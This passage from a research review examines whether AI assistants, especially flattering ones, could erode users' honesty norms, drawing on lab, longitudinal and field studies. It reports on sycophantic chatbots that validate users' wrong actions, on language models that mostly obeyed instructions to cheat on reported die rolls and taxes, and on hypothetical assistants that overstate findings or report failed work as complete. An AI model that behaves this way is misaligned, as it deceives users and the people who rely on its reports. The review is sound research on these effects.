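Norm learning could plausibly explain the effect of defection. After ten rounds with a selfish partner, someone may conclude that players in this game are selfish. They may also be angry, or have decided that cooperation isn't worthwhile. Pure habit is less likely, because the effect remained after Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how often each participant had cooperated in the first game. They could test for norm learning by asking participants, between the games, how many of the others they expect to cooperate. If a selfish bot lowers these estimates, and participants with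 lower estimates then cooperate less, they have probably learned from the bot what to expect of other people.

### Less punishment of wrongdoers

Norms also depend on people being willing to object when someone breaks them. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) found that people were less willing to object after being treated unfairly by an AI than after being treated unfairly by a person. In four experiments, 2,425 people first received an unfair share of money or work from an AI or a human. In a second game, they could give up some of their own reward to punish a different person who had acted selfishly.

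In the first experiment, 12% of participants treated unfairly by an AI punished the selfish person, compared with 19% of those treated unfairly by a human. Punishment was far more common in the other three experiments, probably because punishing the selfish player there also rewarded a fair one, but the gap was still 10 to 13 percentage points. The gap was about the same a year before ChatGPT's release as a year after, so familiarity with chatbots doesn't seem to have mattered much. It also appeared in the last experiment, even though the unfair treatment there concerned participants' time and the punishment concerned money.

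Zhang and colleagues attribute this to people blaming an AI less than a person for the same unfair decision, which leaves them with less desire to see injustice punished. They say this carries over to the next wrongdoer, and describe it as becoming desensitised to bad behaviour. But every experiment compared an unfair AI with an unfair human, and Harrell and Traeger point out that none included a neutral or generous AI. An unfair person may make people angrier and keener to punish than usual, while an unfair AI has no effect. A group that played only the second game would show which of the two had changed people's behaviour.

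People treated unfairly by a human punished more than people treated unfairly by a machine. Simple norm learning predicts the opposite. If unfair treatment teaches people that unfairness is normal, a human's example should teach this at least as well as a machine's, and people treated unfairly by a human should punish less. Blame, which is a form of moral distance, and anger both fit the result better.

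The result still suggests that norms could weaken even if people's beliefs don't change. If a colleague reports a failed merge as complete, the fundraiser will probably be annoyed and may tell him so, but if an assistant does the same, she may just fix the list without blaming anyone. If assistants take over enough of this work, people will get less practice at objecting to false reports. This is conjecture, because Zhang and colleagues studied unfair shares, not false statements.

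### Seeing people as less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, reported effects on people who had not interacted with an AI. In the first of five studies, 195 people watched a robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also slightly more willing to replace factory workers' meals with shakes, house workers in tiny capsule rooms and track their movements with wristbands.

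In another study, 280 people read either that AI had become good at understanding emotions or that it was still bad at it. They then rated an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). The mean rating was 78 among those who had read about emotionally capable AI and 83 among the others (d = 0.27). After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, 65% of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one as a possible prize, compared with 52% of the others. In a further study, people could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer service workers. Of those who had read about an emotionally sensitive virtual assistant, 37% donated, compared with 50% of those who had read about a more limited one.

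Kim and McGill explain this by assimilation, in which an example that comes to mind changes people's view of the whole category. For example, thinking about a politician caught in a scandal lowers people's trust in politicians generally. An AI that seems to have feelings is similar enough to a person to affect how people see each other, but they still think it has less of a mind, so they come to see people as less human. When Kim and McGill added that the robot could see X-rays and infrared light, the effect reversed, and viewers of the dancing robot saw people as more human than viewers of the parkour robot did.

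Moral distance best explains the results, and Kim and McGill measured it directly by asking how human other people seemed. They found no evidence that feeling threatened or wanting power explained the results, and a pretest found no difference in how the two videos affected mood. They suggest that seeing others as less human could encourage cheating, but they didn't measure honesty.

Assimilation could also affect source weight. If people judge honesty the way they judged humanness, a flattering assistant that seems human would make users think people in general flatter more, while one that seems alien would have no effect or the opposite effect. Today's assistants have both humanlike and alien features, since they can console a user after a quarrel and read a 300-page report in seconds. Researchers could emphasise the humanlike features to some users and the alien ones to others, then ask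 both groups how common flattery is among people.

### Apologies after flattery

In the experiments described so far, the machine acted selfishly or unfairly, or was merely present. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, on what people do after an AI flatters them. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts posted on Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that sided with or against the poster. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, sending it eight messages.

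Cheng and colleagues give "Your actions make sense. You did what is right for you" as an example of a sycophantic reply. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up experiment with a similarly flattering chatbot, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They instructed it to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", stay polite and empathic, and not suggest any action, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it.

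Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. They had no neutral group, and found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The table shows the differences between the two groups on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
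| How willing they were to repair things | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

For participants, repairing things meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing their own behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Because the experiments had no neutral group, it is unclear how much of these gaps came from flattery discouraging apologies and how much from criticism prompting them.

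Participants also rated the flattering assistant's replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy hearing that they behaved well, and cite research showing that people consider algorithms fairer when the outcome favours them. Some participants also seem to have mistaken the agreement for an independent judgment. In the experiment that varied the stated source of the advice, flattery had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as objective.

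In that experiment, some people believed that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from a human trusted it more, but the reply had about the same effect on how right both groups felt and how willing they were to repair things. Leib and colleagues likewise found that advice to lie worked equally well whether it came from a human or an AI.

Self-justification explains these results best. The flattering chatbot gave people a reason to think well of something they had done, and it was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Nothing suggests that participants came to think that people in general seldom apologise, or that they don't need to. Researchers could test whether participants' standard has changed by asking them to judge a stranger who had behaved in the same way, and seeing whether flattered users excuse the stranger too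 or only themselves.

This is also not spillover in the strict sense, because the researchers asked about the same conflict that the chatbot had discussed. The flattered participants weren't necessarily dishonest either. If they had come to believe that they did nothing wrong, they weren't hiding a fault they knew about. But the other person in the conflict doesn't know why they are silent, and may learn from the silence that people don't admit mistakes.

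### Warning people about flattery

If flattery works only on people who don't recognise it, a warning should weaken it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a flattering chatbot. A control group saw no banner above the chat, and a second group saw one that said only that the chatbot was an AI. For a third group, the banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". For a fourth, it also said that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

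A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measure. The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity (d = 0.16 to 0.18) and made it seem less objective (d = 0.11). They didn't reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The stronger banners lowered people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, close to the significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. The data are compatible with reductions of up to 0.20, and the researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth finding, so a modest benefit is still possible. It would be small compared with the effect of flattery itself. A rough calculation from Cheng and colleagues' confidence interval suggests that people who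 discussed a real conflict felt about 0.6 standard deviations more in the right if the chatbot flattered them than if it criticised them. The stronger banners' estimated effects on willingness to repair things were close to zero.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, which none of the banners changed. A warning could even make norm learning more likely by pointing out flattery that users would otherwise have thought was sincere. Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people thought of the chatbot, but not how common they thought flattery was among people.

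### Letting a machine do the cheating

Dishonesty could also spread among assistants' users without any flattery, bad example or change in norms. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people take part in a die-roll task with ten rolls, paying one cent for each point reported. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it. The groups that delegated had different ways of instructing the machine:

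| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were very similar in a second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. People were assigned a method at random, and nobody learned how others behaved, so different norms can't explain the differences. Köbis and colleagues attribute them to people's wish to see themselves as honest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can benefit from lies without asking for one. In this report's terms, this is moral distance from the act, with some self-justification.

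Users of chat assistants write their instructions in ordinary language, so the dial probably exaggerates the effect for them. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same task, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, according to the writers' own descriptions. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and people to declare 85%, a small but significant difference.

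Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task. All four, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current models may behave differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced obedience the most.

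The effects of delegating writing to an assistant could easily be mistaken for a change in norms. Suppose the fundraiser asks her assistant to make an appeal "as persuasive as possible", and it writes that school breakfasts help. She never asked it to overstate the study, and she might have written "may help" herself. Someone comparing the charity's appeals from before and after it adopted assistants would find more overstatement, although no one's standards had changed. A researcher could test for this by having her write an appeal without the assistant. If she goes back to "may help", delegation explains the change. If she still writes "help", her habits or her standards have changed too.

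Norm drift could also start with delegation. In Goerg and colleagues' experiments, rule-breaking spread to a dissimilar task only among people who had been free to break the first rule themselves. It isn't known whether delegating a lie to a machine has the same effect as telling one.

### Measuring honesty and norms together

Among these researchers, only Köbis and colleagues measured users' own honesty directly, and they did so while people were instructing a machine or another person, not in their later dealings with somebody else. Cheng and colleagues counted apologies, which comes close to measuring whether people admit mistakes, but the count doesn't separate people who dishonestly stayed silent from people who sincerely believed they had done nothing wrong. The other experiments mainly measured harshness, cooperation, punishment and perceived humanness.

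None of the experiments on spillover or flattery tested whether the AI changed what participants thought people commonly do or accept, though this would not have been hard to test. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* used games that included bots and measured how widely people thought others shared norms of sharing and punishing. The more agreement people perceived, the more they trusted those who followed the norms over those who didn't.

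Leib and colleagues measured both dishonesty and perceived norms, but they asked about norms after the die rolls. By then, participants who had lied had a motive to call lying common. Asking beforehand also has a drawback, because the question may remind people of their standards. Researchers could ask a random half of participants before they act and the rest afterwards, then check whether the timing changed their answers or their honesty.

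## What studies lasting days or weeks have found

Most of the experiments on spillover and flattery lasted an hour or less, but norm drift would take months or years of daily use. Several research groups have had people talk to a chatbot regularly for five days to four weeks. These groups mainly studied loneliness, dependence and advice, and none measured whether participants' views on honesty changed. Their results do show how quickly a chatbot can affect users' attitudes to other people, and that some early effects fade.

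### Three weeks of flattery

The most relevant experiment is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. People with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because agreeing with the user could do harm.

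All three assistants used the same version of GPT-4o. The flattering one had instructions to agree with users and support their views. GPT-4o tends to flatter even without such instructions, so the researchers added a second step to remove affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. The challenging assistant questioned users' views and offered counterarguments.

Participants rated each week how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). Flattered participants were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20).

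Flattery had no significant effect on how much time participants spent with others (d = −0.03), how well they felt other people understood them (d = −0.08), or their intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they may be wrong (d = 0.01). Flattered participants didn't rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person either. With about 340 people in each group, these estimates could be off by up to about 0.15 in either direction, so small effects remain possible. These figures compare flattering assistants with neutral ones, so they don't show the effect of starting to use an assistant.

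We would expect this drop in satisfaction if flattery changed the standard by which users judge other people's responses, and Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues give a similar explanation. Participants with the neutral assistant felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, but with the flattering assistant the gap was 0.13. Once the researchers adjusted for this gap, the difference in satisfaction was no longer significant. But someone who is unhappy with her friends for another reason would also report a smaller gap, so the adjustment doesn't prove that the smaller gap caused the dissatisfaction.

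Dissatisfaction also differs from a change in norms, because a user can be disappointed by a frank friend and still think that friends should be frank. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and three of the study's four main outcomes showed no significant effect.

Participants' preferences about where to seek advice shifted early and then stayed about the same, which doesn't look much like gradual drift. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only participants' feeling that the assistant understood them grew over the three weeks, and it grew fastest with the flattering assistant.

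*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined how often people used a sycophantic, balanced or challenging AI over three weeks as an "oracle" on subjective personal questions, such as how to interpret their relationships. This use rose significantly with the sycophantic AI (p = 0.03), but not with the challenging one (p = 0.06) or the balanced one (p = 0.19). However, a direct comparison of the three trends found no sign that they differed (p = 0.99), so these results don't show that flattery caused the rise. People also asked the challenging AI for more moral judgments as the weeks went on, so flattery isn't the only thing that leads people to consult an AI about right and wrong.

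### Blame and apologies

In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested whether flattered users might be less satisfied with other people because each conversation leaves them thinking worse of whoever they had quarrelled with. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering assistant blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

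This null result seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattered participants apologised less often than criticised ones. But their study had no neutral group, and the null result makes it more plausible that part of the difference came from criticism rather than flattery.

The two experiments also measured different things. A flattered user might blame her sister no more than before, but feel so sure she was right that she doesn't apologise. To test this, researchers would have to count apologies after flattering, neutral and critical conversations. Counting them again after several weeks of use could show whether users become less willing to apologise with each conversation or start to discount the flattery.

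### What people come to accept from chatbots

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tracked norms over time, but they were norms about AI. Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Before the first conversation and after the last, they rated how comfortable they felt with four statements about what is acceptable for people to do with AI. The table shows the average rise in rating points and that rise divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, which can be calculated from the published standard errors.

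| "It is acceptable for people to..." | Rise in points | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Seek advice from AI | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Seek emotional support and care from AI | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Have friendships with AI | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Share intimate information with AI | 0.74 | 0.53 |

Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbot use caused these rises. Participants answered the same questions twice in a week, and after confiding in a chatbot for five days, they had a reason to call doing so acceptable. That could explain why the largest rise was for sharing intimate information.

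The study includes one randomised comparison that bears on norms. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about the user. After five days, the first two groups found it less acceptable to seek advice from chatbots than the third did, by 0.22 and 0.15 points respectively. This suggests that a chatbot's design can, within a week, change what its users consider acceptable, but the evidence is tentative because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests they ran.

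Akbulut and colleagues also report that participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Their figures don't clearly show this. In the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them, participants ended up 0.62 points less comfortable asking a friend than asking the chatbot, on a seven-point scale and after adjustment for their earlier answers. That gap could also appear if participants had become more comfortable asking the chatbot and felt the same as before about asking friends. The question also changed from being about chatbots such as ChatGPT to being about the one participants had been using. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues left the initial answers to their own question about advice out of their main analysis because of a similar mismatch.

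### Effects that change with time

People can react to a chatbot differently after a few weeks than on the first day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

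In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. People seem to get used to whichever tone they hear every day. If this also applies to candour, the participants who gave Naveed and Fain's accurate assistant low ratings for respect might have rated it higher after a month.

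Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants reported more sadness at the end of conversations as the study went on, especially with the warm versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health after four weeks.

Some effects disappear within weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On day 7, the chatbot group felt more need for company and support than the word-game group (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale). The difference remained on day 14 but was gone by day 21.

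Guingrich and Graziano found that companion chatbots had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health, or participants' relationships with family and friends. This is weak evidence that there is no effect, because with the 155 people who finished, the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, the size that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found for satisfaction.

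Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. Humanlike assistants might therefore have more influence on how users deal with people, but part of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. There was a weaker correlation of the same kind among people who played word games, some of whom attributed humanlike qualities to the game.

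Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about. By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out that holidays or the time of year caused both changes.

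People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend, and someone having a lonely month may well talk to a chatbot more. Comparing heavy and light users to look for norm drift would have the same problem, because people already comfortable with flattery may use flattering assistants more.

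### What the studies measured

| Study | Length and participants | Comparison group | Main outcomes | Change in honesty norms measured? | Conduct towards people measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | 3 weeks; 1,364 | Neutral assistant, challenging assistant, or none | Where people seek advice, feeling understood by people, intellectual humility, self-image | No | Only self-reports of time with others and of acting on advice |
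| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 days; 992 | Chatbot with no personal information; no group without a chatbot | Closeness to the chatbot, reliance, disclosure, comfort asking for advice | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks; 981 | Other versions of ChatGPT and other topics; no group without a chatbot | Loneliness (1–4), socialising (0–5), dependence (1–5), problematic use | No | Only self-reported socialising |
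| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks; 183 | Word games | Loneliness, social health, desire for company, perceived social impact | No | Only self-reported effects on relationships |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks; 2,028 | Warmer and colder versions; a separate trial with one conversation | Appeal, attachment, psychological and social health | No | Not among the main outcomes |

Adding questions about honesty would have been easy. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants at the start how important a group of values that included honesty was to them, but didn't ask again at the end. Behavior is harder to measure because people may not notice that they have become less candid, or may not want to admit it.

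### Dropout, repeated questions and paid participants

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review ways of studying chatbots' effects over time. They point out that randomised studies lose participants, that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations, and that volunteers may not be typical. Most of these studies also last only weeks. The longest they list ran for 12 weeks and measured intimacy and self-disclosure.

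Dropout matters most when it is related to what the researchers want to measure. In the three-week flattery study, 15.7% of people with an assistant didn't complete all their sessions, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three assistants. But their reasons may have differed. Some may have left because the challenging assistant annoyed them, and others because the flattering assistant's praise sounded false. If so, the people who stayed with the flattering assistant would include too few who notice flattery, and norm learning depends on people noticing it.

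In their analysis, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included people who had dropped out, using the answers those people had already given. This corrects the bias from dropout only if those answers predict the missing ones well. Akbulut and colleagues, and Guingrich and Graziano, analysed only people who had finished, so their results may not hold for people who drop out.

Being asked the same questions repeatedly can change people's answers. Someone who rates her satisfaction with her social life every week may start to notice its faults, which would exaggerate a change, or repeat last week's answer to seem consistent, which would hide one. These effects should mostly cancel out when comparing groups that answer the same questions. But weekly questions about flattery could also teach participants to spot it in their assistant. In the three-week study, people without an assistant answered only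 an initial and a final survey, while the others also answered questions after each conversation and each week. Any difference between the groups could come partly from these extra questions.

Three of the five studies recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Guingrich and Graziano accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% for their previous work on the site. Such participants are used to following instructions, and some may guess what the researchers hope to find. They also have less reason to rely on the assistant's answers than the fundraiser who wants to know if her appeal is ready to send.

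Paying participants also keeps them talking to an assistant they would otherwise abandon. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let another 500 people try all three assistants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. In everyday life, people can choose whether to use a flattering assistant, so the average effect on everyone assigned to one may understate the effect on those who would choose it.

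Many participants will also have used AI before the study began. About half of those in Fang and colleagues' study already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. If assistants had already changed their standards, a few more weeks of use would add little. In the flattery study, the group without an assistant had no task between surveys, so its members could keep using AI as usual. Both problems would make the difference between the groups smaller than the full effect of using assistants.

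### From weeks to years

A study that finds no change in norms after three weeks can't rule out a large change over several years. The simple model of source weight illustrates this for the user whose belief is worth 100 observations, with a source weight of 0.1. Conversations in the flattery study ended after at most 20 turns, so 12 conversations would give her at most about 240 replies. If she noticed dishonesty in half of them, her estimate of how often people are dishonest would rise from 30% to 34%. After three years of ten replies a day, with the same share dishonest, it would be 48%.

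Based on Deutchman and colleagues' results, the rise to 34% would shift her own moral view by less than half a point on a 100-point scale. A study with a few hundred people in each group would almost certainly fail to detect so small a shift.

A study of people starting their first job could detect an effect that is too small to see in their older colleagues. A belief with the weight of only 10 observations would move from 30% to 44% after the same 240 replies. The average age was 34 in Akbulut and colleagues' study and 40 in Fang and colleagues', so most participants had probably spent years learning how people behave at work.

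Early results can also overstate later effects, as when Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots became less appealing over time. Changes in moral judgments may last longer. Those that Teng and colleagues produced were still visible after two weeks, although their chatbot was instructed to persuade. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

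Some changes might not appear in studies like these, however long the studies ran, because the researchers assigned chatbots to individuals who mostly didn't know each other. If the fundraiser started to round up findings, her colleagues might copy her, and she might then take their behaviour as confirmation that everyone does it. A participant whose colleagues aren't in the study works with people whose assistants haven't changed, and those people's reactions may keep her standards where they were.

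## How dishonesty and norms have been tracked in the field

Researchers outside AI have tracked real dishonesty for years at a time, using exam records, customers' complaints and checks on shoppers. Their main difficulty is explaining why dishonest people often work or live near each other. These people may have influenced each other, sought each other out, or worked under the same lax manager. To show that dishonesty spreads, researchers look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that exposes some people to a bad example but not other, similar people.

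### New colleagues with a record of fraud

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, studied mergers between American financial advisory firms. In their example, two firms merge, and each has a branch in Boston and one in Chicago. The first firm's Boston advisers have a history of fraud, and everyone else has a clean record. After the merger, the second firm's Boston advisers share an office with people who have committed fraud, while its Chicago advisers get new colleagues with clean records. Both groups move from the same old employer to the same new one, so a change in the firm's rules or pay can't explain a difference between them.

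Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They measured fraud by counting customers' complaints about problems such as unauthorised trades and misleading statements, leaving out those that customers withdrew or arbitrators dismissed. Advisers were more likely to commit fraud in the three years after a merger if their new colleagues had a record of it. Dimmock and Gerken put the increase at 37% in a 2018 article for *Harvard Business Review*. About 1% of advisers had a case of fraud in a three-year period, so a 37% increase would mean roughly four more offenders per thousand.

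The effect was stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, which fits the result of Gino and colleagues' T-shirt experiment. When two branches merged, advisers from the larger branch influenced those from the smaller one more than the other way round.

The main weakness of using complaints is that they show what advisers did but not why. Advisers can learn techniques as well as norms from a new colleague. When advisers left Stratton Oakmont, a firm notorious for fraud, their new colleagues elsewhere soon began to commit similar frauds. Those colleagues may have learned how to commit the frauds as well as that other people committed them. Smaller dishonesties, such as changing "may help" to "helps", don't require a technique.

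### Scandals in the news

People can also pick up dishonesty from others they have never met. In *The Power of Example*, Ajzenman (2021) studied cheating in Mexican schools after auditors reported that local officials had misused money meant for projects in poor areas. The auditors published their reports each February, about two years after the misuse, and students sat a national test between April and July. Software compared wrong answers within each classroom and flagged students whose mistakes matched too closely. Ajzenman compared the change in cheating where a report had just revealed corruption with the change where no report had.

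Cheating by secondary school students rose by about 10% after such a report, which is a small increase in absolute terms. According to Ajzenman's online appendix, the software flagged between 1.7% and 6.6% of these students from 2006 to 2010, depending on the year and grade, so a 10% rise is 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

The two-year delay makes the result more convincing, because cheating didn't rise when officials misused the money but did once people could hear about it. Fear of punishment can't explain the change, since schools didn't punish cheating on this test. In a 2018 working paper, Ajzenman also found that the effect was larger where people had considered the governing party honest. Someone who already thinks all politicians steal learns little from another case, and a user who already thinks everybody flatters may learn just as little from an assistant that does.

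The size of the offence also mattered. *Trickle down corruption* (2021), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that the effect was statistically significant only after the worst quarter of cases. This is a reason to doubt that minor dishonesty spreads in the same way, although people may also have heard less about minor cases.

Adults seem to have changed too. In a separate survey, adults interviewed soon after a report gave about 30% more answers that Ajzenman classed as uncivic, such as saying that people need to cheat to succeed. This points to a weakness in the school results, because teachers helped supervise the test. If the scandal made them less strict, students could have copied more without any change in their own standards.

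The rise in cheating was still visible a year later. In *Contagious Dishonesty*, Gulino and Masera (2023) found a much shorter effect in Italian supermarkets where customers scan their own shopping. Records of nearly 300,000 random checks showed that customers were 16% more likely to under-report what was in their trolleys after a local corruption scandal. The increase lasted four days, according to the American Economic Association's *Scandals and moral breakdown* (2023).

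The shoppers had no more to gain from stealing than before. Gulino and Masera have some evidence that stealing troubled the shoppers' consciences less, but if their standards did fall, they recovered within the week. An AI assistant, by contrast, can set a dishonest example every day. Reactions that each last four days might then merge into a permanent one, or users might stop reacting. A study of single scandals can't show which would happen.

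### Teachers who inflate grades

Lavy and Shayo (2026), in *When Teachers Break the Rules*, studied how inflated school grades affected cheating in Israel's school-leaving exams. Inflated grades are closer to an assistant's flattery than official corruption is, because they make a student's work look better than it is and the student benefits. The people who learn of official corruption are also its victims.

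A student's final grade in each subject is normally the average of a school grade and the score on an externally marked national exam. Lavy and Shayo counted teachers as too lenient if their grades in a subject averaged at least 10 points out of 100 above the national scores, and as too harsh if they averaged at least 10 points below. They then looked at how often the authorities disqualified students for cheating in that subject the following year. Each student took about ten exams, so the researchers could compare the same student's conduct in subjects with lenient, harsh and accurate teachers. This rules out the explanation that dishonest students go to schools with lenient teachers.

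Students cheated more in subjects where the teachers had been too harsh. Lenient teachers made no difference on average, but this average conceals opposite effects in different communities:

| | Teachers too lenient | Teachers too harsh |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed communities | More cheating | More cheating, by over twice as much |
| Close-knit communities | Less cheating, by 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points | More cheating, by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points |

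The ranges come from three ways of identifying close-knit communities, such as how many people share a few surnames. For comparison, the authorities disqualified about 0.5% of all exams, and a larger share of those in close-knit communities.

Lavy and Shayo think that students imitate teachers who break the rules but also want to repay kindness, and a student caught cheating can cause trouble for the teacher and the school. In close-knit communities, the wish to repay kindness is stronger. Schools in areas where students reported more mutual respect with their teachers showed the same pattern, which remained when the researchers adjusted for the students' own grades.

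The study has two main weaknesses. It counts only the cheating that the authorities caught, and the researchers inferred the students' motives instead of measuring them. Students may also have seen high grades as generosity rather than rule-breaking.

If Lavy and Shayo are right, people may copy dishonesty less readily when it benefits them than when it harms them. But few users would feel that they owed an assistant anything or had to protect it from trouble. Without that motive, which held back students in close-knit communities, users would be more like the students in mixed communities, where leniency led to more cheating.

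### Honesty in 23 countries

All these studies measured reactions to a particular bad example. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, asked instead whether people who grow up surrounded by rule-breaking are less honest. They ranked countries by an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003. At least eight years later, they had 2,568 students in 23 countries do the same die-roll task.

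Each student privately rolled a die twice in a cup and was asked to report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, and a 6 earned nothing. Honest reports would average 2.5 units, and students who always claimed the maximum would average 5. The second roll allows a milder kind of cheating, reporting whichever roll pays more. A student who does this can tell herself that she only bent the rule, because she did roll the number she reported. If everyone did this, the average would be 3.47 units.

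Students from countries with less rule-breaking claimed 3.17 units on average, and those from countries with more claimed 3.53, a small difference compared with the variation between individuals (d = 0.23). In countries with more rule-breaking, fewer students were completely honest, but the share who claimed the maximum whatever they rolled was unrelated to the index. Gächter and Schulz conclude that people use the dishonesty they see around them to judge how much of their own they can justify.

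This is close to what norm drift predicts. The fundraiser who writes "helps" can point to a study with the wording "may help", just as the student can point to a second roll. If assistants changed standards in the same way, we would expect more exaggeration but no more outright invention.

However, the comparison can't show that rule-breaking made the students less honest. The students were too young to have caused the corruption of 2003, but something older, such as poverty or a culture of loyalty to family over strangers, could have produced both the corruption and their attitudes. Gächter and Schulz tested several such factors and found, for example, that students from more individualist countries claimed less. With only 23 countries, these influences are hard to separate.

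### A radio drama as the source

A broadcast may be a closer precedent for an AI assistant than a colleague, a mayor or a teacher, because it also reaches many people with the same voice. *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (Paluck, 2009) describes a year-long experiment in Rwanda, ten years after the genocide. Some people listened to *New Dawn*, a radio drama about two fictional communities whose quarrel over land and government favours turns violent. The story parallels the history of Hutus and Tutsis without mentioning ethnicity. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth movement for peace, and other characters speak out against leaders who call for violence. A control group listened to a drama about health.

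Listeners to *New Dawn* came to see social norms differently on matters such as intermarriage, trust and open dissent, and their behaviour changed too, but their personal beliefs changed little. Tankard and Paluck found a similar difference between perceived norms and personal beliefs after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage.

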